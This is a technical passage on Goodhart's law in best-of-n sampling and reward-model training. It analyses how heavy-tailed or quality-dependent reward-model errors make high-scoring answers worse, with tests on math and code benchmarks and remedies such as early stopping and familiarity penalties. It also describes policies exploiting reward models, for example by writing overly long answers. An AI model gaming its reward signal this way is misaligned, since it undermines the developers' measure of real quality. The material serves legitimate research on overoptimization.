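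If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which has heavy tails, an even split is only about a third as likely as the whole 6 coming from one component. A very high score then nearly always comes from quality alone or error alone, and the more likely source is whichever produces values of that size more often. Densities proportional to exp(−|x|) are an intermediate case, in which all ways of dividing the 6 into two positive parts are equally likely.

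Whether picking the highest-scoring answer is safe depends on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are, not just on its standard deviation. A normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. Student's t-distribution is also bell-shaped, but it has heavier tails, especially when it has few "degrees of freedom". With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it exceeds 6 about once in 1,000 draws. If quality is normal and the errors follow this t-distribution, an answer that scores far above 6 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error.

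### Selection that gains nothing and selection that gains without limit

Kwa and colleagues turned this reasoning into two theorems. They model selection as accepting any answer whose score is at least t, and ask what happens to the average true value as t rises. Taking the best of n has a similar effect, since the winner usually comes from roughly the top 1/n of scores. If f is the density of the true value V, and the error X is independent of V, then

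E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv.

Selection therefore gives answers of quality v a weight of P(X ≥ t − v), the probability that the error is large enough to bring the score up to t. This weight never falls as v rises, because a better answer can reach t with a smaller error. So when errors are independent of quality, the selected answers are never worse on average than a random one, however heavy the tails, which meets the weakest standard of safety.

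Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the average true value of the accepted answers also returns to its starting average as t rises, leaving them no better than random answers. The error X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does. V must have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X, meaning that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

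The proof compares the chance that an answer of a given quality scores above a cutoff with the same chance for an answer of quality 0. Suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. With a cutoff of 1,000, an answer of quality 10 needs an error above 990, so it is only (1,000/990)³ ≈ 1.03 times as likely to pass as an answer of quality 0. Selecting for high scores therefore hardly favours better answers within the ordinary range of quality.

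Kwa and colleagues then show that answers outside that range have a negligible effect on the average. They use a boundary h(t) that rises with t, but slowly enough that the weights between −h(t) and h(t) stay nearly equal. Answers with quality below −h(t) are rare, and selection makes them rarer. Answers with quality between h(t) and t − h(t) require both good quality and a large error, which is much less likely than a large error alone. Above t − h(t), quality accounts for nearly the whole score, but the condition on V's tail makes such answers too rare to matter.

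That condition requires p > 1 because a genuine answer of quality t adds t to the total, so even a small share of such answers can lift the average. Suppose the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/tᵃ for quality and 1/tᵇ for error. The theorem then requires a > b + 1. If a is between b and b + 1, nearly all the accepted answers are lucky, but the few genuine ones are so good that the average quality still grows without limit.

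Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero. Normal errors meet this condition. A standard normal error exceeds 5 about 1% as often as it exceeds 4, and exceeds 10 less than 0.01% as often as it exceeds 9. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted answers grows without limit as t rises. For any quality level c, an answer worse than c is accepted only if its error exceeds t − c, while an answer better than c + 1 is accepted whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes far rarer than the smaller one, so almost none of the accepted answers are worse than c. This is true for every c, so the average eventually passes any level. The argument works even if high quality is much rarer than large errors.

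Neither of the two theorems covers exponential tails, such as those of a Laplace distribution. Suppose quality is normal, the errors follow a Laplace distribution, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At high cutoffs, the weight on quality v is then proportional to exp(√2·v), and the average true value levels off at √2, or about 1.4. Exponential tails count as light by the usual definition, so light tails alone do not guarantee unlimited gains.

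The theorems describe limits, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection for n up to 65,536. In all but the most extreme case, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between score and quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality rose throughout. With log-normal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first, but in five of six combinations it began to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it kept rising until n was near the top of the range. In the most extreme case, the errors came from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, and selection never clearly improved quality.

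### When quality has an upper limit

Quality often has a maximum. An answer to a mathematics problem, for example, cannot be better than correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what extreme scores reveal in such cases. Let p be the density of the error, and let

ψ(x) = −d/dx log p(x),

which is the rate at which the logarithm of the density falls. Attributing one more unit of a score s to quality leaves one unit less for the error to explain, and an error that much smaller is about exp(ψ(s)) times as likely. If ψ(x) approaches a limit λ as x grows, the expected quality of answers with extreme scores approaches

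E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)].

Normal errors with standard deviation σ have ψ(x) = x/σ², which grows without limit, so the expected quality approaches the maximum. For Laplace errors of scale b, λ is 1/b, and the expected quality levels off between the average and the maximum. For t-distributed errors with ν degrees of freedom, ψ(x) is roughly (ν + 1)/x, which tends to zero, so the formula gives E[V], the average quality of all the answers.

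Suppose half the answers are correct, and each answer's score is its quality (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) plus an error. The table shows the chance that an answer is correct given its score.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 82% | 92% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Laplace errors, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| t-distributed errors, 3 degrees of freedom | 64% | 75% | 75% | 60% | 51% |

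With the t-distributed errors, an answer that scores 100 is less likely to be correct than one that scores 1. Gui and colleagues calculated that the best number of answers to draw in this case is 11, compared with 5 for errors with one degree of freedom and 22 to 24 for errors with five degrees. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these numbers, though it reduced the benefit of selection.

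The three regimes also differ in how fast the winner's expected quality approaches its limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, it approaches its plateau exponentially fast, so extra answers soon add almost nothing. With normal errors, it approaches the maximum very slowly. If quality is spread evenly up to its maximum, the remaining gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 answers to 100 million.

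Gui and colleagues also show that expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality, if ψ(x) never falls as x rises. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. If ψ falls anywhere, as it does for every t-distribution, a higher score will sometimes mean lower expected quality for some pair of quality levels. This extends the result that picking the highest estimate is optimal when projects have equal normal errors. It also explains the trouble with Demski and Garrabrant's signal, which is always off by 10 and so never has smaller errors.

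### A test with up to 512 answers

Gui and colleagues checked the three regimes by simulation. In their main test, quality was uniformly distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the maximum 1.73. They combined this distribution with nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 54 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers and computed the average quality of the highest-scoring answer for n up to 512. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

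With normal errors, quality rose all the way to n = 512 at every correlation. With Laplace errors, no clear decline appeared. With t-distributed errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, quality fell after a peak at all six correlations. These 24 combinations were the only clear declines. (The ninth kind of error grew with the size of the quality, so it was not independent.)

With a higher correlation, the decline started at a larger n and was smaller. For errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the drop by n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. For errors with 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02. Correlation therefore helps determine how large n can safely be, but not whether there is a limit.

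When errors had 30 degrees of freedom, quality rose all the way to n = 512, but it must eventually return to its average because these errors are heavy-tailed. The advantage over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. For ν = 30 to reach 0.08, n would have to be 512¹², or about 3 × 10³². The decline would begin much earlier, but still far beyond the largest n tested. When errors are large relative to the range of quality, Gui and colleagues estimate the best n as one divided by the chance that a t-distributed variable exceeds √ν, which is around 300,000 for ν = 30.

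A small defect can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose one answer in 100,000 gets an error from a heavy-tailed distribution, and all the others get normal errors. A set of 512 answers contains a heavy-tailed error only about 0.5% of the time, so quality would appear to rise steadily in a test up to n = 512. But nearly all answers with extreme scores would have heavy-tailed errors, so at much larger n the quality of the chosen answer would fall back to the average for all answers. A test up to some n therefore cannot rule out a decline at a larger n, unless there is independent reason to believe that the errors are not heavy-tailed.

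### Correlation within the selected group

El-Mhamdi and Hoang judge a signal by its correlation with true value among the selected options. Call this correlation ρ_α, where α is the share of options selected. They call Goodhart's law weak if ρ_α falls to about zero as α shrinks, and strong if it becomes negative. The example with normal distributions at the start of this section shows why true value need not fall when the correlation does.

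| Answers selected | All | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and quality | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Average quality | 0 | 1.24 | 1.88 | 2.80 |

The correlation falls because the selected scores are close together. In the top 0.01% they have a standard deviation of 0.32, whereas the quality of answers with any one score has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the score is a poor guide to which of these answers are better. But average quality keeps rising as the cutoff rises, because the lowest-scoring answers are removed, and these are still slightly worse on average than the rest.

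With exponential errors and quality between 0 and 1, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero among answers that score above a certain cutoff. When an exponential error exceeds a given level, the average excess is the same whatever the level. Good and bad answers above the cutoff therefore have the same average score, and raising the cutoff further doesn't change the average quality of the answers above it.

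Power-law errors make the correlation between quality and score negative among answers that pass the cutoff, with the worst answers scoring highest on average. Suppose quality again lies between 0 and 1, the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, and the cutoff is 10. Errors above x then average 1.5x. Answers of quality 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, so those that pass score 15 on average. Answers of quality 1 need an error of only 9, so those that pass score 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average.

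El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that when quality also follows a power law, the correlation turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. But their formula gives a negative correlation only if the two exponents differ by more than 1, which matches the condition a > b + 1 above. With a smaller difference, the correlation stays positive as it approaches zero, and average quality keeps growing.

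As a rule of thumb for power-law errors, they warn against selecting a smaller share than α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the signal and quality across all the options. At a correlation of 0.9, the rule allows selecting only about the top half, and at 0.99, the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These thresholds look too strict. They come from an approximation for very small errors, and the derivation multiplies by √12 where it should divide, which makes the errors 12 times too large. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors whose tail falls as 1/x³, and a correlation of 0.9, direct calculation gives an average quality of 0.74 in the top half, 0.89 in the top 12%, 0.77 in the top 1% and 0.65 in the top 0.1%. The best share to select is about an eighth, and even the top 1% is slightly better than the top half. The correlation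 within the top 1% is −0.18, although these answers average 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a random pick. A negative correlation is a sign that selecting harder would lower quality, but the selection so far may still have been worthwhile.

Majka and El-Mhamdi later redefined "weak" and "strong" in terms of the average true value. Goodhart's law is weak if that average stays below its maximum no matter how strong the selection is, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by theirs, because the average quality returns to 0.5 instead of falling to 0. The normal example is their benign case. Independent errors can never produce a strong Goodhart's law in the newer sense, because selection never makes the average lower than that of a random pick.

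### Limiting the effect of rare errors

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so taking their logarithms, or rescaling them in any other way that preserves the order, doesn't change which answer is selected. Capping the scores can change it, because all answers above the cap tie for first place. If the winner is picked at random from the tied answers, its expected quality approaches the average quality of all answers above the cap as n grows, instead of continuing to fall. To use a cap, the developer has to know roughly where to put it.

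El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest combining several measures with independent errors. Averaging them reduces the typical error, but one huge error can still dominate the average, so its tail is as heavy as that of the worst measure. A median is less affected, because the median of three scores has an error above x only if at least two of the scores do. If each score has a small probability p of such an error, the median's probability is about 3p², so a tail that falls as 1/x³ becomes one that falls as 3/x⁶. The tail is still heavy, but the quality of the chosen answer starts to decline only at a much larger n. Reward models trained on the same human judgments are likely to share many of their errors, and a median would do little to reduce those.

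## Picking the best of n answers when errors depend on quality

If errors are independent of quality, picking the highest-scoring of n answers never does worse on average than picking at random, though it may gain very little. There is no such guarantee for real reward models, because the size of their errors may depend on the kind of answer. For example, errors might be small for conventional, correct proofs and large for strange, wrong ones.

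An unbiased signal's errors can still depend on quality. If the error averages zero at every level of quality, so that E[X | V] = 0, then X and V × X both average zero over all answers, so error and quality are uncorrelated. But the errors can still be more widely spread at some levels of quality than at others. The pool described earlier, in which everyone who scored 70 was worth only 40, was unbiased and failed for this reason.

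### Errors that affect only ordinary answers

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which all the errors are normally distributed. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1, about two-thirds of the total, get errors with a standard deviation of 2. All other answers get a score equal to their quality. The table shows the average quality of the answers that score above a cutoff, for this signal and for one whose errors have the same distribution at every level of quality.

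| Cutoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors for ordinary answers only | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Errors for all answers | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 2.09 |

The first signal is more accurate, but at a cutoff of 4 it yields only a third as much quality as the second. Under the first signal, an excellent answer worth 2 always scores exactly 2, while a mediocre answer worth 0 scores above 4 about 2% of the time. Fewer than one in 500 of the answers above that cutoff scored that high because of their quality. When errors have the same spread at every quality level, excellent answers can also be overrated, and they need a smaller error than mediocre ones to pass the cutoff.

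The limit for the first signal is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. A limit of 0 would mean that extreme selection gains nothing. Errors are equally wide for qualities from −1 to 1, so very high scores tend to come from answers near the top of that range. To score 10, an answer worth 1 needs an error of 9, which is about 11 times as likely as the error of 10 that an answer worth 0 needs. However, the average rises slowly, and the best 16% of answers are better than even the limit. Selection on this signal therefore beats a random pick at every cutoff in the table, but a higher score often means a worse answer.

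### How the widest errors win

Picking the highest-scoring answer can also do worse than picking one at random. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. The errors in the scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones.

| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
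|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is correct | 63% | 75% | 56% | 32% | 2% |

The reason is visible in the formula for the normal density. If errors at quality v have a standard deviation of σ(v), the logarithm of the density of a score s is, apart from a constant,

−s²/2σ(v)² + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/2σ(v)² − log σ(v).

The first term grows with s² and depends only on the width of the errors. Quality first appears in the second term, which grows in proportion to s. In the example, higher quality adds s to the log odds that an answer is correct, while the narrower errors subtract 0.18s². At a score of 3, quality adds 3 and the narrower errors subtract 1.6, so quality matters more. At a score of 8, the width of the errors matters more, because quality adds 8 and the narrower errors subtract 11.5.

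Gui and colleagues prove the general result for quality that has a lower and an upper limit, and normal errors whose standard deviation varies smoothly with quality and is largest at a single quality level. As n grows, the expected quality of the highest-scoring answer approaches that level. Selection therefore eventually does no better on average than picking at random if errors vary most for average answers, and it eventually picks the worst answers if errors vary most for those.

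When errors are equally wide at every level of quality, the s² term is the same for all answers, so the choice depends on the s·v term, which favours the best. The s·v term also favours the best over the worst when errors are equally wide at the top and bottom of the range and narrower in between. Gui and colleagues tested such a case, with a quality range symmetrical around zero and errors proportional to the distance from zero, and quality rose up to n = 512. If the worst answers had been further from zero than the best, their errors would have been the widest and they would eventually have been picked as n grew.

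The harm can appear at small n. In another simulation, Gui and colleagues spread quality evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and made the errors widest for the worst answers. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, quality peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 by n = 512. Quality can't exceed 1.73 and random answers average 0, so the chosen answers were by then worse than random ones on average. At a correlation of 0.8, quality peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60, even though the score ranked the better of two answers first 83% of the time. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not declined by n = 512, but the theory predicts that it will at larger n. When the errors were widest for the best answers instead, quality was highest at n = 512 at every correlation.

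### Errors that are correlated with quality

A signal can also be biased, with errors that tend to rise or fall with quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied the case in which quality and error are jointly normal with means of zero. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. Among answers that score above a high cutoff m, the average quality is then roughly

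m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Normal errors that are correlated with quality consist of a part proportional to quality, (c/a)V, and a remainder that is independent of quality. The signal is therefore (1 + c/a)V plus an independent normal error, so the correlation only changes the scale of quality in the signal. As long as 1 + c/a is positive, stronger selection keeps raising quality without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi guarantee this by assuming that quality varies more than the error does. Without that assumption, c can be lower than −a, and expected quality then falls as the score rises. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

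A mild negative correlation makes the signal better calibrated. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the average quality of the accepted answers is about 0.71m when c = 0.25, 0.8m when c = 0 and m when c = −0.25. In the last case the signal is calibrated because it underrates good answers and overrates bad ones by just enough to cancel the effect of selecting for luck, as shrinkage does.

Their second case has a much worse outcome. Quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. In one version, every error is at least 1, and an answer of quality v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x² − 1)). At any fixed quality above zero, this probability falls very quickly as x grows. But the spread of the errors grows without limit as quality approaches zero, and over all answers the chance of an error above x is 1/x², a heavy tail.

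Almost every extreme score therefore belongs to a nearly worthless answer. The average quality of the accepted answers eventually falls as 1/m², and is about 0.0025 at a cutoff of m = 20. This is the strong Goodhart's law, which independent errors can never produce. The signal is biased because every error is positive, but giving each error a random sign would remove the bias and leave the accepted answers just as bad.

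### When wrong answers overtake correct ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n on problems with checkable answers as a contest between correct and wrong answers. If a share p of answers are correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. The chosen answer is correct only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one.

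Suppose the scores of both groups are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean, they usually win when n is small. The top score of each group rises by roughly its standard deviation times √(2 log n), so if wrong answers are more widely spread, their top score rises faster. It catches up when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n),

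which gives the turnover number

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

In the example above, correct answers have a mean advantage of 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, so n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 reduces n* to e², or about 7. The value of n* is so sensitive because it grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the gap in means to the gap in standard deviations.

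Yano and colleagues caution that n* gives only the rough scale of the best n. The two agreed well in their simulations, but n* can be far off. For the two examples, with half of all answers correct, direct calculation gives these chances of picking a correct answer.

| Answers drawn (n) | 1 | 5 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations 1 and 1.25 (n* ≈ 3,000) | 50% | 70% | 74% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
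| Standard deviations 1 and 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) | 50% | 65% | 56% | 34% | 12% | 2% |

In the second example, the best n is about 5, close to n*. In the first, it is about 30, a hundredth of n*, and selection remains better than a random pick until n is around 50,000. The gap arises partly because √(2 log n) overstates how high the top scores are, and partly because accuracy starts to fall long before the two groups are evenly matched.

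If the scores of correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. This holds even if correct answers score lower on average, though accuracy then falls before it recovers. If the scores are also normally distributed, the chance of failure shrinks only roughly as a power of n, whereas with a perfect checker it shrinks exponentially, because one correct answer among the n is enough.

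Yano and colleagues tested which case is typical by scoring answers to mathematics problems with six reward models, each on three pairings of problem set and language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. By the normal formula, selection should eventually fail in nearly every combination.

That conclusion is too strong, because variance also reflects very low scores, which cannot mislead best-of-n. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail below the average than above it for all six reward models, so much of their extra variance came from very low scores. Across a larger collection of problems, overall accuracy was higher at n = 8,192 than at n = 32 for all four reward models that Yano and colleagues tabulate. Either most declines in accuracy begin beyond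 n = 8,192, or the normal formula exaggerates the danger.

### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues looked for declines directly. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, as is usual, none of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset showed a statistically clear decline up to n = 256.

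The four reward models then scored the answers without the question. With one of them, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 now peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256, and the top 1% of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. Accuracy showed no clear decline with the other three models on MATH-500, or with any of the four on GSM8K.

The unfamiliar format seems to have mattered more than the missing question. Tulu normally receives a user's question followed by an assistant's answer, but in this test the answer arrived as the user's message. When Gui and colleagues restored the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the best n rose to 96 and the later drop was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Pairing each answer with the wrong question made the scores less accurate but also caused no clear decline. The failure therefore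 looks extremal, in that the format took Tulu outside the range where its scores were informative.

Gui and colleagues ran a wider test on PPE, a public benchmark from 2024 that has 32 answers to each question from four language models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved Python programs.

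Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed the expected rise and fall. It peaked at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three others made results worse from n = 2 onward and had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32. The remaining two lost less.

These failures came less from extreme scores than from the reward models' poor accuracy on programs in general. All six ranked a correct program above a wrong one at most 54% of the time, and four did so less than half the time. Checking their ordinary accuracy alone would have revealed the problem. The wrong programs with high scores tended to be polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function does.

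The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The top eighth by Eurus's scores were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. An n that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

Small pools can also miss rare defects, as in the earlier example of rare heavy-tailed errors. The chance that at least one answer falls in the top 0.1% of scores is 3% at n = 32 and 23% at n = 256, but almost 100% at n = 10,000. A reward model with a defect in that top 0.1% could pass both of Gui and colleagues' tests and still fail for a developer who draws thousands of answers. Gui and colleagues also could not estimate the shape of the error tails from 32 answers per question, so they had no basis for predicting what happens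 at larger n.

### Choosing a limit from labelled answers

The most direct remedy is to use the n that gave the highest accuracy on answers already labelled right or wrong. One pool of labelled answers is enough to calculate expected accuracy at every n up to the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues also prove that, as n rises, accuracy changes direction no more often than expected quality does as the score rises. If quality rises with the score and then falls, accuracy has a single peak, and a developer can stop at the first real decline.

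They tried this on PPE by splitting the questions into two halves. If the top eighth of answers in one half were correct less often than average, they chose the best n from that half and used it on the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. Compared with always using 32, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six bad ones. The best n in those six was 1 or 2, so the remedy mostly meant ignoring the reward model.

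A softer rule, which picks at random but favors higher-ranked answers, gained 0.68 and 9.2 points, so the hard limit was not clearly better. The correctness of the top eighth was also not a much better warning sign than the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, the first measure distinguished cases in which a limit helped from cases in which it did not 98% of the time, and the second did so 97% of the time.

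### Stopping early without labels

Labels are often unavailable when a model is in use. Yano and colleagues' alternative needs only the scores. After drawing at least 32 answers to a question, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the correct answers. If the distribution with the lower mean has the wider spread, the method estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many answers.

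| Reward model, n = 8,192 | Accuracy, full n | Accuracy, early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

The method hardly changes overall accuracy, so its main benefit is that it uses less computation. It helped on the problems where selection had lowered accuracy. With the last reward model in the table, accuracy on those problems fell from 19.0% at n = 32 to 5.7% at n = 8,192, while early stopping kept it at 11.6%. But nobody can identify those problems in advance, and early stopping prevented less than half of the loss on them.

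It also depends on correct answers having the higher average score. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher average in 11% of cases. This usually does no harm, because the method then does not stop. Stopping could prevent a later recovery only if the correct answers also had the wider spread, which was true in 1.4% of cases.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach lowers the scores of answers unlike those the language model usually writes, on the assumption that the reward model's errors are larger on such answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they use its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and pick the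 answer with the highest result.

They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions, then tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (a varied set of reasoning problems). Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
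| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also improved the best result. On the other two tests, picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. This suggests that the scores were of little use there, and that much of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers. The penalty would be a drawback on problems whose best answers are unusual. Its effect also depends on what the small network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

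### Adapting caution to the scores

A method with a fixed amount of caution misses good answers when the scores are reliable. *Inference-Time Pessimism*, an earlier method, picks an answer at random with probabilities that rise only in proportion to the score. It avoids severe declines in quality but soon stops improving. Soft best-of-n uses probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, so it finds more of the good answers but is also more likely to pick a bad answer whose score is too high.

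Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose a rule between these two for each question. They put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and use the top √n of them to estimate a number κ, which is large when many answers score close to the maximum. The probability of picking an answer with score r is then proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

Here λ sets the overall strength of selection, and κ₀ is the median of κ over all questions. The rule is nearly exponential when κ is small, where α is close to 1, and nearly linear when κ is large, where α is close to 2. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, but they mean that scores crowd near the top of a bounded scale, not that a few scores are enormous.

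They compared the methods for n up to 1,024 on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multiple-choice questions, using three language models and several reward models. Ordinary and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while the linear rule levelled off early. The adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than the linear one and avoided the decline. But with fewer than about 50 answers, the estimate of κ can be too noisy to be a good basis for choosing the rule.

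A more basic difficulty is that the scores alone are not enough to identify the correct answers. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" would leave every score unchanged but turn the best choice at large n into the worst. Using any method without labels therefore requires some outside reason to believe that high scores, or familiar answers, tend to be good. In Gui and colleagues' tests on PPE, the spread of the top scores predicted where a limit on n would help less well than chance, although they could not test *Best-of-Tails* itself on those data.

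## Training against a learned model of human preferences

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer the usual one, even if the reward model saw nothing like it in training. Developers have often noticed that answers eventually get worse as training continues, but measuring this carefully takes very many human judgments.

### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true value of an answer. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters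 against each of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller reward models' own scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model and on the method. The first formula peaks at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at 7.4 times the KL. (The second formula is probably wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.) The best-of-n formula passed a real test. The researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

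Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This is weak evidence that a more capable model does not exploit its reward model faster, since the experiment covered only two language model sizes.

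The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Whatever the size of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Lucky errors and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different failures. If errors are independent and normal, as in the earlier best-of-n example, ideal training raises the average score by 2√KL and the average quality by √KL, so quality keeps rising, but only half as much as the score. This is regressional failure, and it appears as the difference between a and the slope of the reward model's own score.

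A decline therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues propose extremal failure, which they think accounts for most of b. A reward model learns from answers that the original language model wrote. If the longer answers among these are usually better, it may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training then makes answers longer and longer, until they are well outside the range where longer answers are usually better. Engineers call such a change in the reward model's inputs distribution shift. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

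The division is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, and the experiment did not test it directly. Independent errors with heavy tails can also make quality rise and then fall, as they do in best-of-n.

### How much a set of comparisons can achieve

The 2022 experiment gave no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the values of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the answers' values, and the policy may move at most K nats from the original. The average gain in true value, G, then satisfies

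G ≤ τ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

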